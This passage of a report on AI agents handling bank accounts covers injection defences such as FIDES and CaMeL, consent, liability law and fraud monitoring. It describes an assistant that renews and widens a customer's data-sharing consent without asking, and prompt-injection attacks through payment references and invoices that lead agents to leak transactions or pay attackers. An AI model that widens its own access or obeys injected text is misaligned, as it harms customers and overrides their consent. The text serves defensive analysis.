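Writing the whole program in advance works poorly when a step depends on the results of earlier ones. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative from Microsoft called FIDES. Its planner chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, but the software hides untrusted data from the planner.

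FIDES suits bank records well because a transaction contains both fields the planner can see and text that should be hidden from it. The planner can see the amount and date of a transfer, but a variable name replaces the payment reference. It can therefore count a stranger's one-cent payment without reading the attached message.

Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the software gives the result the stricter label of each kind. The result is untrusted if any of the data is untrusted, and only people who may read all of the data may read the result. For example, if Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

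FIDES then applies two main rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data. A stricter version requires the inputs to be trusted too.
- The agent may send data to a set of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of people allowed to read the data.

The second rule would stop an agent from emailing the customer's salary to a stranger, even if the stranger had persuaded it to try.

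Sometimes the planner needs to know what a hidden text contains. If it opens the text, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the rules block payments for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore lets the planner ask a reader a question and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. For example, the planner could ask, "Does the landlord's message announce a rent increase?" An attacker may cause a false "yes", but a single word has no room for an instruction, so a developer can reasonably let the planner see it.

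Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o, leaving out the restricted answers because few of the tasks needed them. The table compares it with a basic agent, each with and without the rules:

| Agent | Banking tasks completed, no attack | Successful injections in all four settings |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 98.8% | 152 |
| Basic with rules | 37.5% | 0 |
| FIDES without rules | 65.0% | 21 |
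| FIDES with rules | 52.5% | 0 |

The zeros exclude some attacks that AgentDojo's automatic check counted as successful. FIDES with rules had three of these, and the researchers inspected them and concluded that none was a real success. Across the different agents, the excluded cases included attacks that changed only the wording of a text, without affecting the agent's actions or leaking private data. A bank customer might take a false sentence more seriously than the researchers did.

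Costa and colleagues' labeling method also helped, because they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A real bank doesn't have a list of the fields that attackers will use. The zeros are therefore good evidence that the rules work when the labels are right, but weaker evidence that a developer will label the fields correctly.

FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so a poisoned description could still influence the planner, although the rule on recipients might prevent a data leak. The rules also do not stop outsiders from inferring private information from the agent's actions. If an agent pays a supplier only when the balance exceeds 1,000 euros, a supplier who knows about the condition learns from the payment that the balance was above that amount.

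### What the protection costs

With the FIDES rules, the agent completed roughly half as many banking tasks as an unprotected agent. Many of the tasks it could no longer complete involved reading a file and following its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so the rules blocked the payment, as the designers intended. A landlord's letter that says "please pay 1,200 euros from January" is hard for the software to distinguish from an attack.

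Hiding text can also make an agent's decisions worse. In one task, the customer wanted the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without reading the transaction's description. No rule forbade this, and AgentDojo counted the task as completed.

CaMeL also makes agents less useful. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 6 of the 16 banking tasks and 49 of the 97 tasks overall. The rules blocked at least six of the banking tasks. In other failures, the planner wrote a bad program, and the researchers expect stronger models to do better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, also predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.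 FIDES did complete more tasks with o1, a model trained to reason at length, than with GPT-4o.

Better models will not recover every lost task, however. Costa and colleagues found that in about 44 per cent of the banking tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on the data the agent finds. If those data are untrusted and the rules forbid acting on them, the rules will block a better planner too. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed could not handle tasks in which the agent must choose its next step from what it reads.

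Extra computation is a smaller obstacle for most bank tasks. CaMeL and FIDES call a second model whenever they need to interpret untrusted text. Wang and colleagues did not time either, but they timed two other defences that use extra model calls to check an agent's actions. One nearly doubled the running time and the other tripled it. A customer might not mind waiting 15 seconds instead of five for a bill payment, but a bank with millions of users would notice the cost of the extra computation. Another defence, Progent, ran faster than the unprotected agent, but this was because it refused so much, and it completed fewer than 30 per cent of the tasks.

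Someone also has to write the rules, which in CaMeL are short pieces of code, one for each tool that changes something. The four AgentDojo settings needed 28 rules, only five of them for the simulated bank. One of those five requires a new password to come from the user. Labelling the data is probably more work, because a developer has to decide who could have written each field. If a field mixes a payer's words with the bank's, as the British transaction narrative does, the safe choice is to distrust the whole field.

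CaMeL checks a rule only when the program reaches the relevant tool, so a long task can fail at the last step. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs and, if the program breaks a rule, sends the planner an explanation. It can also enforce an order of events, such as "confirm a new payee before paying". In a test with seven deliberately unsafe programs for a computer-security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL was not built to express, so the result is weak evidence of how often such errors occur in practice.

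Adding rules to an existing agent is no substitute for the full design. Nguyen and colleagues built a filter inspired by CaMeL, but without its interpreter or separate reader, for agents that type commands into a computer terminal. The filter did not measurably reduce successful attacks on any of five models, and with GPT-4o-mini the share of tasks completed fell from 54 to 31.5 per cent. Terminal commands are unusually hard to check because one line of text can do almost anything. A payment tool has separate fields for the payee and the amount, which are much easier to check.

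Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommend building agents for specific applications instead. For bank accounts, this favours a bank's own assistant or a dedicated bill-paying app, because the developer knows all the tools and can write rules for them. Users of a general assistant choose its connectors themselves, often in combinations that nobody has reviewed.

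### Limits on what the agent may write

An agent that cannot make a forbidden payment can still show the customer a false message or a link that leaks data. Simple limits on its output help, and ordinary code can enforce them after the model finishes.

The app can remove any web address not on a short approved list and refuse to load images from anywhere else. This blocks leaks in which the agent adds an account balance to the end of an address. Users lose little, since few questions about a bank account require a link to an unfamiliar website. Blue41 also recommends preventing assistants from freely asking for login details or starting sensitive processes.

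Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injected instruction could also make an agent hide private information in an ordinary-looking email, using non-printing characters that people cannot see. An app can delete those characters before it sends anything. It can also restrict the reference on an outgoing payment to an invoice number of at most ten characters, which is too short to hold a complete European account number.

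Templates are stricter still. For a question about spending, the planner could write "You spent [total] on groceries in November", and ordinary code could add up the amounts and fill in the total, so no payment reference would enter the answer. If the customer asks what a particular payment was for, the app could display the reference in a separate box labelled "message from the payer", so that it does not look like advice from the assistant.

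None of these limits can detect a false statement in ordinary text. If an assistant writes its own answers, an attacker could replace a forbidden link with a request to call a phone number. The app could also block unknown phone numbers, but a false statement that a refund has arrived contains no link or number to block.

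## Consent, payment approval and liability

The customer usually has to judge whether the account number on a new supplier's invoice is genuine when approving the payment on screen, because neither narrow permissions nor careful agent design can establish this. What the agent can do before then depends on the access the customer granted on an earlier screen. If the customer decides wrongly, or the agent pays without showing any screen, payments law determines who bears the loss.

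### What a consent screen should tell the customer

A customer who connects an agent normally sees one screen from the provider and another from the bank. The bank knows which licensed firm wants access and to which accounts. It usually doesn't know that the firm uses an agent, or which company runs the model, so only the provider can explain this to the customer. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will not change that, because its agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), forbids banks to verify the consent a customer has given to a provider.

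The provider's screen should cover at least the data, the actions, the duration and the companies involved. The table shows how it might do so for an invented bill-paying agent:

| Question | Vague answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent read? | Your account information | Your household account's balance and its transactions since 1 September, including messages from people who paid you |
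| What can it do? | Help you manage your money | Prepare payments, which you approve at your bank |
| How long does this last? | Until you disconnect | Until 4 March 2027, unless you renew it yourself |
| Who will see the data? | Our trusted partners | Our company, and the AI company (named here) that runs the model |

If the same agent can also open the customer's mailbox or a web browser, the consent screen should list that access too, because what an attacker could trick the agent into doing depends on the combination.

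The model provider is the easiest recipient to leave out of a consent request. EU data-protection law allows a firm to list categories of recipients instead of names, so "providers of AI services" may be lawful, but a customer learns little from it. A name can also go out of date, because an app can switch to another company's model overnight. The app should tell the customer before it sends any data to the new company.

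People may pay little attention even to a clear consent screen. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) found in *Android Permissions* that only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to permissions when they installed a phone app. Only 3 per cent of respondents to their online survey correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The study did not cover bank accounts, and logging in at a bank may make people more careful. But an agent's future behaviour is harder to describe than a phone app's access to the camera.

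### Assistants that manage consent

Some customers may never see later consent screens. In an example from FDX, a customer asks an AI assistant to connect a bank account to a financial app and "keep it connected". Twelve months later the permission expires, and the assistant renews it without asking the customer. Six months after that, the app requests access to investment accounts for a new feature. The assistant compares the request with its understanding of the customer's financial goals and approves it. Three years after the original instruction, the customer has not seen any further requests.

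In this example, the customer ends up sharing investment data without having agreed to it, even though no attacker is involved and each of the assistant's decisions might be defensible. A dishonest app could also exploit the arrangement, because it writes the request that the assistant evaluates. It could describe the new access misleadingly or include hidden instructions for the model.

Existing rules offer uneven protection against an assistant renewing its own access. In the EU, the bank must authenticate the customer again after 180 days, and an assistant cannot pass this check unless it controls both authentication elements, such as the password and the phone. British customers reconfirm access with the provider without logging in at the bank, so an assistant that can operate the provider's app could reconfirm access itself.

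An assistant's power to renew a permission should be separate from its power to widen it. A customer can sensibly tell an assistant to keep an existing connection active for a year, because the customer already knows what it covers. Customers can't give informed consent in advance to wider access that an app has not yet requested.

### The case for delegation

People stop reading prompts that appear too often. FDX calls this consent fatigue and warns that repeated prompts also defeat the purpose of delegating a task. If every payment needed approval, a household that makes 25 payments a month would have to approve 300 a year and notice if one of them was fraudulent.

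Many useful tasks also require the agent to act while the customer is busy or asleep. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays every supplier invoice matching an approved purchase order. The business has already approved the purchase, so a second approval for each invoice may add little if software has properly compared the invoice with the order.

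The newsletter Open Banker suggests that a single strong customer authentication could link an agent to its verified user, so that the agent would not need a new one for each payment. This would be convenient, but customers would lose the chance to spot a wrong payee when approving a payment, and an agent that had been deceived would still be correctly authenticated.

The middle course is to give the agent authority for a limited time and require it to ask again before risky steps. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) recommends combining limits on amount and frequency with lists of permitted payees and conditions that trigger a fresh approval. For a bill-paying agent, the obvious triggers are a new payee, a changed account number for an existing payee, an unusually large amount, or a request for more data. The agent could then pay the usual electricity bill overnight but would need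 the customer's approval before paying a new roofer.

Ordinary code has to apply these triggers, because if the model decides whether a payment is risky, an attacker can include a reassuring explanation in the invoice to influence the decision.

The PSR will require customers to authenticate when they raise a spending limit remotely, and the increase will take effect only after four hours by default. The bank must notify the customer when someone requests the change and again when the delay ends. The delay and notices would give the customer time to stop an agent that tried to raise the limit just before a large transfer. Customers can shorten the delay or opt out of it, but that change also takes effect only after the existing delay.

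### What makes an approval worth having

An approval protects the customer only if the screen shows the payment the bank will make and the agent cannot complete the step itself. A question in the agent's chat window meets neither condition. A model that has followed hidden text in an invoice could display "Shall I pay Weber Roofing 480 euros?" and then prepare an order with J. Novak's account number, which the customer never saw.

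The bank's own app is more reliable because ordinary code takes the payee and amount from the payment order. The bank can also add facts that the attacker cannot change, such as the account holder's name from the payee check and the customer's payment history. A message like "You have paid Weber Roofing three times, but never to this account" would help more than a long account number. EU law does not require banks to show this comparison.

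TrueLayer's *The three levels of agentic autonomy* describes a quicker way to approve payments. An agent planning a wedding finds a band and sends the customer a notification asking whether to pay a £200 deposit. The customer can approve it with a tap, without visiting the bank, because they have already authorised payments on that site up to a set amount. The tap is a useful check if ordinary code creates the notification from the payment order. If the model writes the notification, the customer cannot rely on it to verify where the money is going, and the set amount is the main protection.

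An agent that controls the customer's phone or reads its text messages may be able to approve its own payments. Customers should therefore approve payments on a device the agent cannot control, preferably with a fingerprint or face scan.

Without further safeguards, an agent or thief with the customer's login might set up the bank's app on another device and approve payments there. The PSR will require strong customer authentication to activate the app remotely and will impose a four-hour delay by default. The bank will also have to notify the customer through different communication channels. The delay will not apply to the app a new customer uses to join the bank.

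### Signed statements of intent

A signed statement of intent can record what the customer wanted before the agent started work, whereas an approval screen records a decision about one payment. Verifiable Intent, an open standard from Mastercard and Google, lets an agent present cryptographic evidence of the customer's instruction for merchants and payment firms to check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates for a similar purpose.

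A signed payment instruction protects the customer better when it is precise. Suppose a customer signs an instruction to pay Weber Roofing up to 500 euros by 31 December and includes the roofer's known account number. Software could reject a payment to another account because it would not match the instruction. If the customer signs only "pay the roofing invoice, up to 500 euros", the same payment could pass.

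A valid signature proves that someone with the customer's key signed a particular text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the customer understood the text or that it was accurate. If the agent can use the key without the customer, the signature doesn't even prove that the customer was involved.

FDX also sees a possible use in data sharing, because a firm could check that an agent's request traces back to a real decision by the customer. In its example of the assistant, the original instruction to keep the app connected would not match the later request for investment accounts. The bank or provider would still have to check the statement and refuse any request it does not cover.

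Signed statements could matter most after something goes wrong. Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. The firm recommends recording who gave consent, what it covered, which limits applied, whether the customer authenticated again and what the agent did. A signed instruction would help a customer whose agent ignored it if the wording is precise, but might help the bank if it is vague.

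### The permission dashboard

The PSR will require each bank to provide a dashboard, inside its normal website or app, where customers can see their ongoing permissions. It will cover access to account data and permissions for multiple or recurring payments, but not one-off payments. For each permission the bank must show:

- the provider's name and the account concerned;
- the purpose and the categories of data;
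- the date of the consent and how long it lasts;
- the dates on which the provider accessed the data.

Customers will be able to withdraw permissions there, and the bank must keep a record of withdrawn and expired ones for two years. A customer who had forgotten about an assistant's connection could find it and see that the assistant still reads the account every night.

The bank will depend on the provider for much of this information. The provider must report a new consent without undue delay, and the bank is required to display only what the provider supplies. The required information does not include whether the provider uses an agent or which company runs its model. But according to the regulation's preamble, the purpose should show whether the provider consolidates data for the user's benefit or to pass it to a third party, which might alert some customers to an outside model provider.

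The dashboard must also be neutral. The bank may not use discouraging language about outside services or prompt customers to withdraw a permission. This protects licensed competitors from banks that want to frighten customers away, but it could also make it harder for a bank to warn that agents in general carry a particular risk.

An agent with the customer's bank login could also open the dashboard. The PSR lets users reverse the withdrawal of a permission within 48 hours, so the agent might restore a permission the customer had just withdrawn unless the bank asked for authentication. The dashboard cannot create a permission for a provider that has never had one.

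### When a payment is authorised under PSD2

Under Article 64 of PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. The payer and the payment provider agree on the form of consent, which can cover one payment or a series. Lawyers have to apply this rule to AI agents, which its drafters did not have in mind.

A customer who approves the 480-euro payment to Novak in the bank's app has consented in the agreed form, so the payment is probably authorised, even though an attacker's hidden text led to it. PSD2 gives no general right to a refund for authorised transfers. Article 88 also protects a bank that sent the money to the account number in the payment order, although the bank must make reasonable efforts to recover it.

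Liability is less clear if the customer never saw the payment. Suppose the customer told the agent to pay Weber Roofing's invoice, but the agent ordered a payment to Novak and the bank used an exemption from authentication. Taylor Wessing argues that when an agent buys something that does not meet the customer's criteria, the payment is generally unauthorised. The provider that enabled the customer to use the agent would then generally be liable. Taylor Wessing writes about agents that misread a product or invent facts, but the same reasoning would apply to an agent that an attacker had deceived.

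A bank could argue the opposite. The customer chose the agent, allowed it to submit orders and agreed that those orders would count as consent. The bank received a valid order and never saw the instruction behind it. On this view, the agent's mistake is a matter between the customer and the company that operates the agent.

Taylor Wessing's reading fits the directive better when the instruction was specific. A customer who said "pay Weber Roofing" did not consent to paying Novak. The bank's argument is stronger if the customer said "pay any invoice that arrives, up to 500 euros", because a forged invoice would fall within that instruction. Ashfords describes the general problem as an authorised agent producing an unauthorised outcome, and argues that fintech firms need a better answer before such payments become common.

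PSD2 requires customers to take reasonable steps to keep their login details safe. If a customer gave an agent their password and access to their phone, the bank might call this gross negligence, though it would have to prove it. A customer found grossly negligent can be liable for the entire loss, even if the payment was unauthorised.

### Proof and refunds under PSD2

If a customer denies having authorised a payment, Article 72 requires the payment provider to prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and free of technical faults. Records showing that someone used the customer's payment instrument are not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. A payment initiation provider must prove the same points for the part of the payment it controlled.

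Evidence about a disputed payment is harder to assemble when an agent was involved. The bank has the payment order, the provider may have a record of the agent's tool call, and a separate AI company may have the conversation that explains both. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that a provider that cannot understand why an agent made a decision may be unable to rebut the customer's claim.

Article 73 requires the customer's bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the customer and reports them to the authorities. This applies even if another firm initiated the payment. The customer in the example would therefore claim the 480 euros from the bank, not from the company that built the agent. If the payment initiation provider was responsible, it would have to compensate the bank and might then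 have a contractual claim against the AI company.

Under Article 74, a customer whose payment instrument is lost, stolen or misappropriated may be liable for up to 50 euros of an unauthorised payment. The customer is not liable if the bank did not require strong customer authentication, unless the customer acted fraudulently. A bank that lets an agent's payment through without this authentication therefore takes on more of the risk if the payment was unauthorised.

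Business customers can have weaker protection because PSD2 allows a bank and a business to agree that Articles 72 and 74 will not apply. A company should therefore check its contract before it lets an agent pay invoices.

### What the PSR changes

Parliament has yet to approve the PSR, but its substance is unlikely to change. Berryman reported that the chair of Parliament's economic committee had said in May that the committee chair would recommend accepting the Council's position without amendment. The main changes for a disputed agent payment are:

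| | PSD2 | PSR |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must prove | Authentication, accurate records and no technical fault | The same record-keeping points, and that the customer authorised the payment |
| Before rejecting a claim | No specific duty to ask for the customer's account | The provider must invite the customer to explain what happened |
| Suspected gross negligence | The next-day refund exception mentions only fraud | The bank may investigate, but must refund or explain its refusal within 15 business days |
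| Deadline for reporting | 13 months | 18 months |
| Refund for an authorised payment | No general right | In certain cases, including impersonation of the customer's bank |

The PSR also contains a new rule that a payment is not authorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the customer's consent. The regulation gives stolen login details as an example. A customer could argue that an attacker who takes control of an agent through hidden text has initiated the payment in much the same way. The bank could reply that the agent initiated it with the customer's permission and that the attacker only supplied false information, as in ordinary invoice fraud.

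The customer's argument is plausible for an extra payment that only the attacker wanted. It is weaker if the customer saw Novak's name on the bank's screen and approved the payment. Under the regulation's preamble, courts should consider the conditions in which a customer gave consent, but a payment can be authorised even if someone manipulated the customer.

Parliament had wanted a test more favourable to customers, under which authorisation would require the payer's intention, based on full knowledge of the amount, recipient and purpose. A customer who approved a payment to Novak in the belief that Novak collected money for the roofer would have had a much better claim under that test. DIGITALEUROPE's *PSR* (2024), a response from the technology industry, objected that the test was too subjective, and the wording does not appear in the agreed preamble's discussion of authorisation.

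Under Article 59 of the agreed text, the PSR's new refund for impersonation covers only consumers whom a fraudster manipulated by posing as their own payment provider through channels attributed to that provider. It would not cover a consumer tricked by someone posing as a roofer. To get the refund, the consumer must report the fraud to the provider and the police, and must not have been grossly negligent. Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* describes the refund more broadly, as full reimbursement for authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money.

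A phishing message inside a bank's own assistant, like the one Blue41 produced, could fit this rule well because it appears to come from the bank and is shown in the bank's app. If it persuaded a consumer to transfer money, the bank would struggle to argue that the fraudster had not used its channel. The same message in ChatGPT would be a weaker case. If the attacker deceived only the agent, the rule may not apply, because it requires manipulation of the consumer.

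Customers may also get a refund if a provider's safeguards failed. The PSR requires one when a payment goes wrong because a provider did not perform the payee-name check properly. EU law already has a similar rule for euro transfers, and the PSR will extend it to other transfers 27 months after entering into force, according to Arthur Cox (2026). Arthur Cox adds that the PSR links failures in transaction monitoring to refunds. But if an attacker gave the agent both Novak's account number and Novak's name, the name check would have worked correctly and the customer could not rely on the name-check rule.

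These changes will give banks a reason to require approval for each payment. A bank cannot refuse a licensed provider just because the provider uses an agent, but the bank may have to refund the customer first and recover the money later. An approval in the bank's own app is the best evidence it can obtain. Customers may therefore see more prompts, including for payments that banks could lawfully exempt.

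The refund rules do not cover stolen data. The PSR excludes account information services from its articles on refunds and payment liability because these services do not move money. A customer whose agent leaked three months of transactions would have to seek compensation under data-protection law and show what harm the leak caused.

### The British reimbursement rule

British banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud since October 2024. The rule covers domestic transfers through Faster Payments, the main instant payment system, and CHAPS, which handles large payments. It protects consumers, very small businesses and small charities up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, so the bank that holds the fraudster's account also has a reason to look for suspicious customers.

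Unlike the EU's impersonation refund, the British rule covers fraud by criminals who pose as a roofer. If a customer approved a £480 payment that went to Novak instead of Weber Roofing, the bank would normally have to refund it, though it could deduct up to £100.

According to PIF (2024), an industry group, customers should also pay attention to their bank's warnings and report fraud promptly, no later than 13 months after the last payment. A warning counts only if it makes clear how likely the payment is to be a scam, so a routine message about a mismatched name may not be enough. The bank can refuse reimbursement only if the customer was grossly negligent, and it cannot use this exception against a customer whose vulnerability contributed to the fraud.

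The rule on authorised push payment fraud assumes that a criminal deceived a person. If the agent read the invoice, dismissed the bank's warning and sent the money under an existing permission, the customer may not have believed anything false or seen any warning. In May, Freshfields (2026) found no guidance on who is liable for fraudulent payments made through an agent, and suggested that the approach to authorised push payment fraud might serve as an analogy. If regulators do not extend the rule to these payments, the customer would have to argue that the payment was unauthorised, a question on which British law still follows PSD2.

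### Regulation E in the United States

In the United States, Regulation E limits consumers' liability for unauthorised electronic transfers, which it defines as transfers that someone else starts without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or login within two business days of discovering the loss is liable for at most $50. After that, the maximum rises to $500. Liability can exceed $500 if the consumer does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that lists it.

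An exception applies when a consumer voluntarily gives someone else a card, code or other means of access. The consumer is then fully liable for that person's transfers, even those that exceed the permission given, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. The official commentary on the regulation gives the example of a family member or co-worker.

A bank could apply the same reasoning to a consumer who shares a password with an AI agent. It could argue that the consumer gave the agent access, and that the agent merely exceeded its permission when it paid a thief. This is much harsher on the consumer than Taylor Wessing's reading of PSD2, under which the customer would generally get a refund for a payment outside their instructions.

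The consumer could reply that the exception refers to a person, which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, although the company that operates an agent is an organisation. According to FDX, it is unresolved whether an agent legally counts as the user, a service provider or a separate actor. If a consumer runs the agent on their own computer, there may be no other organisation involved, and the bank could argue that the consumer started the transfer.

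## Detecting misuse and cutting off access

The company that runs an agent (its operator) can see the text the model reads and the tools it then calls. The third-party provider sees how the agent uses the customer's access token, and the bank sees data requests and payment orders. When an attacker deceives an agent, each of these firms therefore has only part of the evidence.

### What each party can see

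Suppose a stranger sends a customer one cent with instructions in the payment reference. The next day, the customer asks an agent how much they spent on groceries. The agent reads the reference along with the other transactions, then emails the stranger the past three months of transactions.

The customer's bank has a record of the one-cent transfer and a routine request for transactions, but not of the agent's email. The open banking provider knows which customer's token it used and whether the customer had the app open. The agent's operator has the customer's question, the payment reference and the email, and could notice that a question about groceries gives the agent no reason to email anyone. The operator cannot tell whether the stranger who sent the cent has also sent one to thousands of other people, but the stranger's own bank could find out quickly.

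| Party | What it sees | Signs it can watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's bank | Incoming transfers, data requests, payment orders | Similar one-cent transfers to many customers; a first payment to an unfamiliar account |
| Third-party provider | Its use of every customer's token | Many requests while the customer is absent; a sudden rise in the data an agent requests |
| Agent's operator | The conversation, outside text and tool calls | A tool call that the customer's request does not explain |
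| Payee's bank | Money entering and leaving the attacker's account | A new account that receives money from many strangers and soon empties |

To reconstruct the attack, an investigator could start with the bank's record of the data request and find the matching entry in the provider's log. This step is fairly easy in the EU because Article 35 of the technical standards (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) requires providers to give the bank clear references to the customer, the session and any individual payment. The investigator would then look for the same reference in the operator's log, beside the tool call that caused the request. The entries just before that call would show what the model had read.

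The operator's log is the least reliable record, because Article 35 applies to payment firms and the operator may not be one. A licensed provider can reduce this problem with a contract that requires the operator to save the session reference with every tool call.

EFR recommends that financial institutions log each tool call with its inputs and outcome, and link it to the agent and the user's session. It also recommends tamper-evident logs, in which nobody can change an entry without leaving a trace. This protects the evidence if an attacker injects text instructing an agent to delete it, though the agent should not have a tool that can edit the log. The log should also record where each piece of text came from, or investigators may be unable to tell a payer's words from the customer's.

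The operator also has the best chance to stop an attack, because its software handles each tool call before anything reaches the bank. In one of EFR's examples, fixed rules block a refund if an agent changes the recipient's account number, and every attempt triggers an alert. EFR also recommends circuit breakers, which automatically halt an agent when something goes wrong. For example, an operator could disable the payment tool after two blocked attempts and ask the customer what they wanted.

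### The monitoring that EU law requires

Article 2 of the European Commission's technical standards requires payment firms to monitor transactions so that they can detect unauthorised or fraudulent payments. The firms must consider what is typical of the customer when the login details are in normal use. They must also take into account at least:

- lists of stolen or compromised authentication elements, such as passwords;
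- the amount of each payment;
- known types of payment fraud;
- signs of malware while the customer authenticates;
- unusual use of any device or software that the firm itself supplied.

Most of these factors are better at detecting stolen passwords than deceived agents. When hidden text in the 480-euro roofing invoice replaces the account number, nobody has stolen a password or installed malware, and the amount is what the customer expects. The check on the firm's own software could cover a bank's assistant but not an outside agent. Checking for known types of fraud is more promising, because a bank that has heard of such invoices can look for payments that combine a familiar supplier's name with a new account number.

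Article 2 covers payments, so it does not require a bank to look for an agent that reads transactions and leaks them. It also sets no deadline for the monitoring. Under one interpretation put to the EBA, monitoring need not happen in real time because strong customer authentication already protects the payment. However, authentication gives little protection if the customer has authenticated an instant transfer to the wrong account.

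The PSR will be stricter. Article 83 of the agreed text (Council of the EU, 2026) requires the payer's provider to monitor a payment before executing it, and the payee's provider to do so before making the money available. For instant transfers, this monitoring must happen in real time (Arthur Cox, *PSD3 And PSR*, 2026). The check at the payee's end could help with the roofing invoice, since J. Novak's bank may notice that a private account is suddenly receiving business payments from strangers.

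Banks will also have to base their monitoring on past online access to accounts as well as past payments. This might let a bank treat an unusual burst of requests for account data as a warning sign before a payment, although the regulation doesn't mention agents. It lists the data a payer's bank may process for monitoring, including the payment history, the payee's account number, the customer's typical behaviour, the device and the range of internet addresses. The list doesn't clearly cover the customer's conversation with an agent, which would often be the best evidence of what the customer wanted.

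If the payer's bank cannot show that both providers monitored a payment, it must refund the payer, unless the payer acted fraudulently. The bank only has to prove that the monitoring took place, not that it worked, so a customer whose bank checked the payment to Novak and found nothing suspicious could not get a refund under this rule.

The PSR will also require payment firms to exchange data when they have objectively justified reasons to suspect a customer of fraud. One bank's suspicions about Novak could therefore help another bank stop the next payment. The firms may share account numbers and transaction details but not profiles of how a customer typically behaves. A firm also may not close an account because of another firm's report without making its own assessment. These arrangements cover only payment firms, so an AI company that discovers malicious payment references will need another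 way to warn the banks.

A change under the PSR will give banks less opportunity to notice a problem. The bank will authenticate the customer only the first time a provider reads the account, unless the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The provider will take over the 180-day check and may use its own authentication method.

The EBA must draft technical requirements for monitoring within a year of the regulation's entry into force. It could use them to address agents directly.

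### Why models of human behaviour fail

Many banks build a profile of how each customer normally behaves, including how fast they type, which phone they use and when they log in. A fraudster with a stolen password tends not to match this profile. The bank can then ask for more proof of identity or stop the payment.

An agent that connects through open banking produces few of these signals. It does not type, and it may work at any hour. Its requests come from the provider's server, so thousands of customers may appear to share one device. An agent that logs in with the customer's password does fill in the bank's web pages, but not in the way the customer would. A bank that compares its behavior with the customer's profile will therefore tend to flag it, even when it is doing what the customer asked.

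The bank could instead learn what is normal for the agent. This would prevent many false alarms, but a hijacked agent would also match that profile, because it is the same software on the same server with the same token. An agent's normal behaviour is also harder to define than a script's. FDX describes agent behaviour as adaptive and non-deterministic, meaning that the same request can lead to different calls on different days.

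A monitoring system with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms because fraud is rare. As an invented example, suppose customers' agents make a million payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. A system that catches 90 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine payments would produce 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct. A bank therefore cannot simply treat every unusual agent as an attacker.

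Banks can still use signals about the payment itself, such as an unfamiliar payee, to detect misuse. If the bank asks the customer to approve the payment in the bank's own app, it can also check the customer's phone and behaviour, provided the agent does not control that phone.

### The agent that calls every five minutes

FDX gives an example of suspicious behaviour that breaks no individual rule. A legitimate agent has permission to read a customer's checking account and normally does so once a day. It then starts calling every five minutes and fetches the full transaction history each time, instead of only the new entries. The number of calls per day is:

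**24 × 60 ÷ 5 = 288**

Making 288 requests in a day looks like an attempt to harvest data, but the token's scope permits each request, and FDX notes that a fixed rate limit may not catch the pattern.

Suppose the history contains 300 transactions from the past 90 days. The agent would receive 86,400 transaction records a day, although only three or four of the transactions would be new.

The usual limit in the EU is four unprompted calls in 24 hours, so 288 would be 72 times the limit. A provider might try to avoid the limit by marking all 288 as customer requests. The bank could reasonably doubt that, since few customers check their account every five minutes, day and night.

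The bank may never see the 288 calls, because a provider can fetch the transactions four times a day, store a copy and let the agent query the copy any number of times. The provider would then look compliant to the bank, and only the provider could notice that the agent had started behaving strangely.

Counting calls helps more against faulty software and excessive data collection than against a careful thief, who needs only one call to get the whole transaction history. Repeated calls would mainly add new transactions, which could matter to someone tracking the customer's movements.

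FDX would like controls that adapt to the agent's behaviour and to what the customer authorised, but considers this an unsolved problem. A provider could start more simply, by giving the agent only the transactions that have arrived since its last call. This would reduce the 86,400 records to a handful and stop the agent from reading the same malicious payment reference every morning. If a customer asked a question that needed older records, the provider could release them for that question alone.

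### Agents that identify themselves

According to FDX, a bank dealing with an agent has to identify the agent, its operator, the model behind it, and the customer or other agent that delegated the task. FDX finds that current methods usually identify at most one of these. In open banking, the provider's certificate already identifies a licensed firm, so the problem is most serious when an agent logs in through the bank's website with the customer's password.

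Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare is developing, lets bots identify themselves to websites with a digital signature. The bot's operator publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. The bot signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature against the public key. A signature is much harder to fake than the line of text that browsers and bots ordinarily send to identify themselves.

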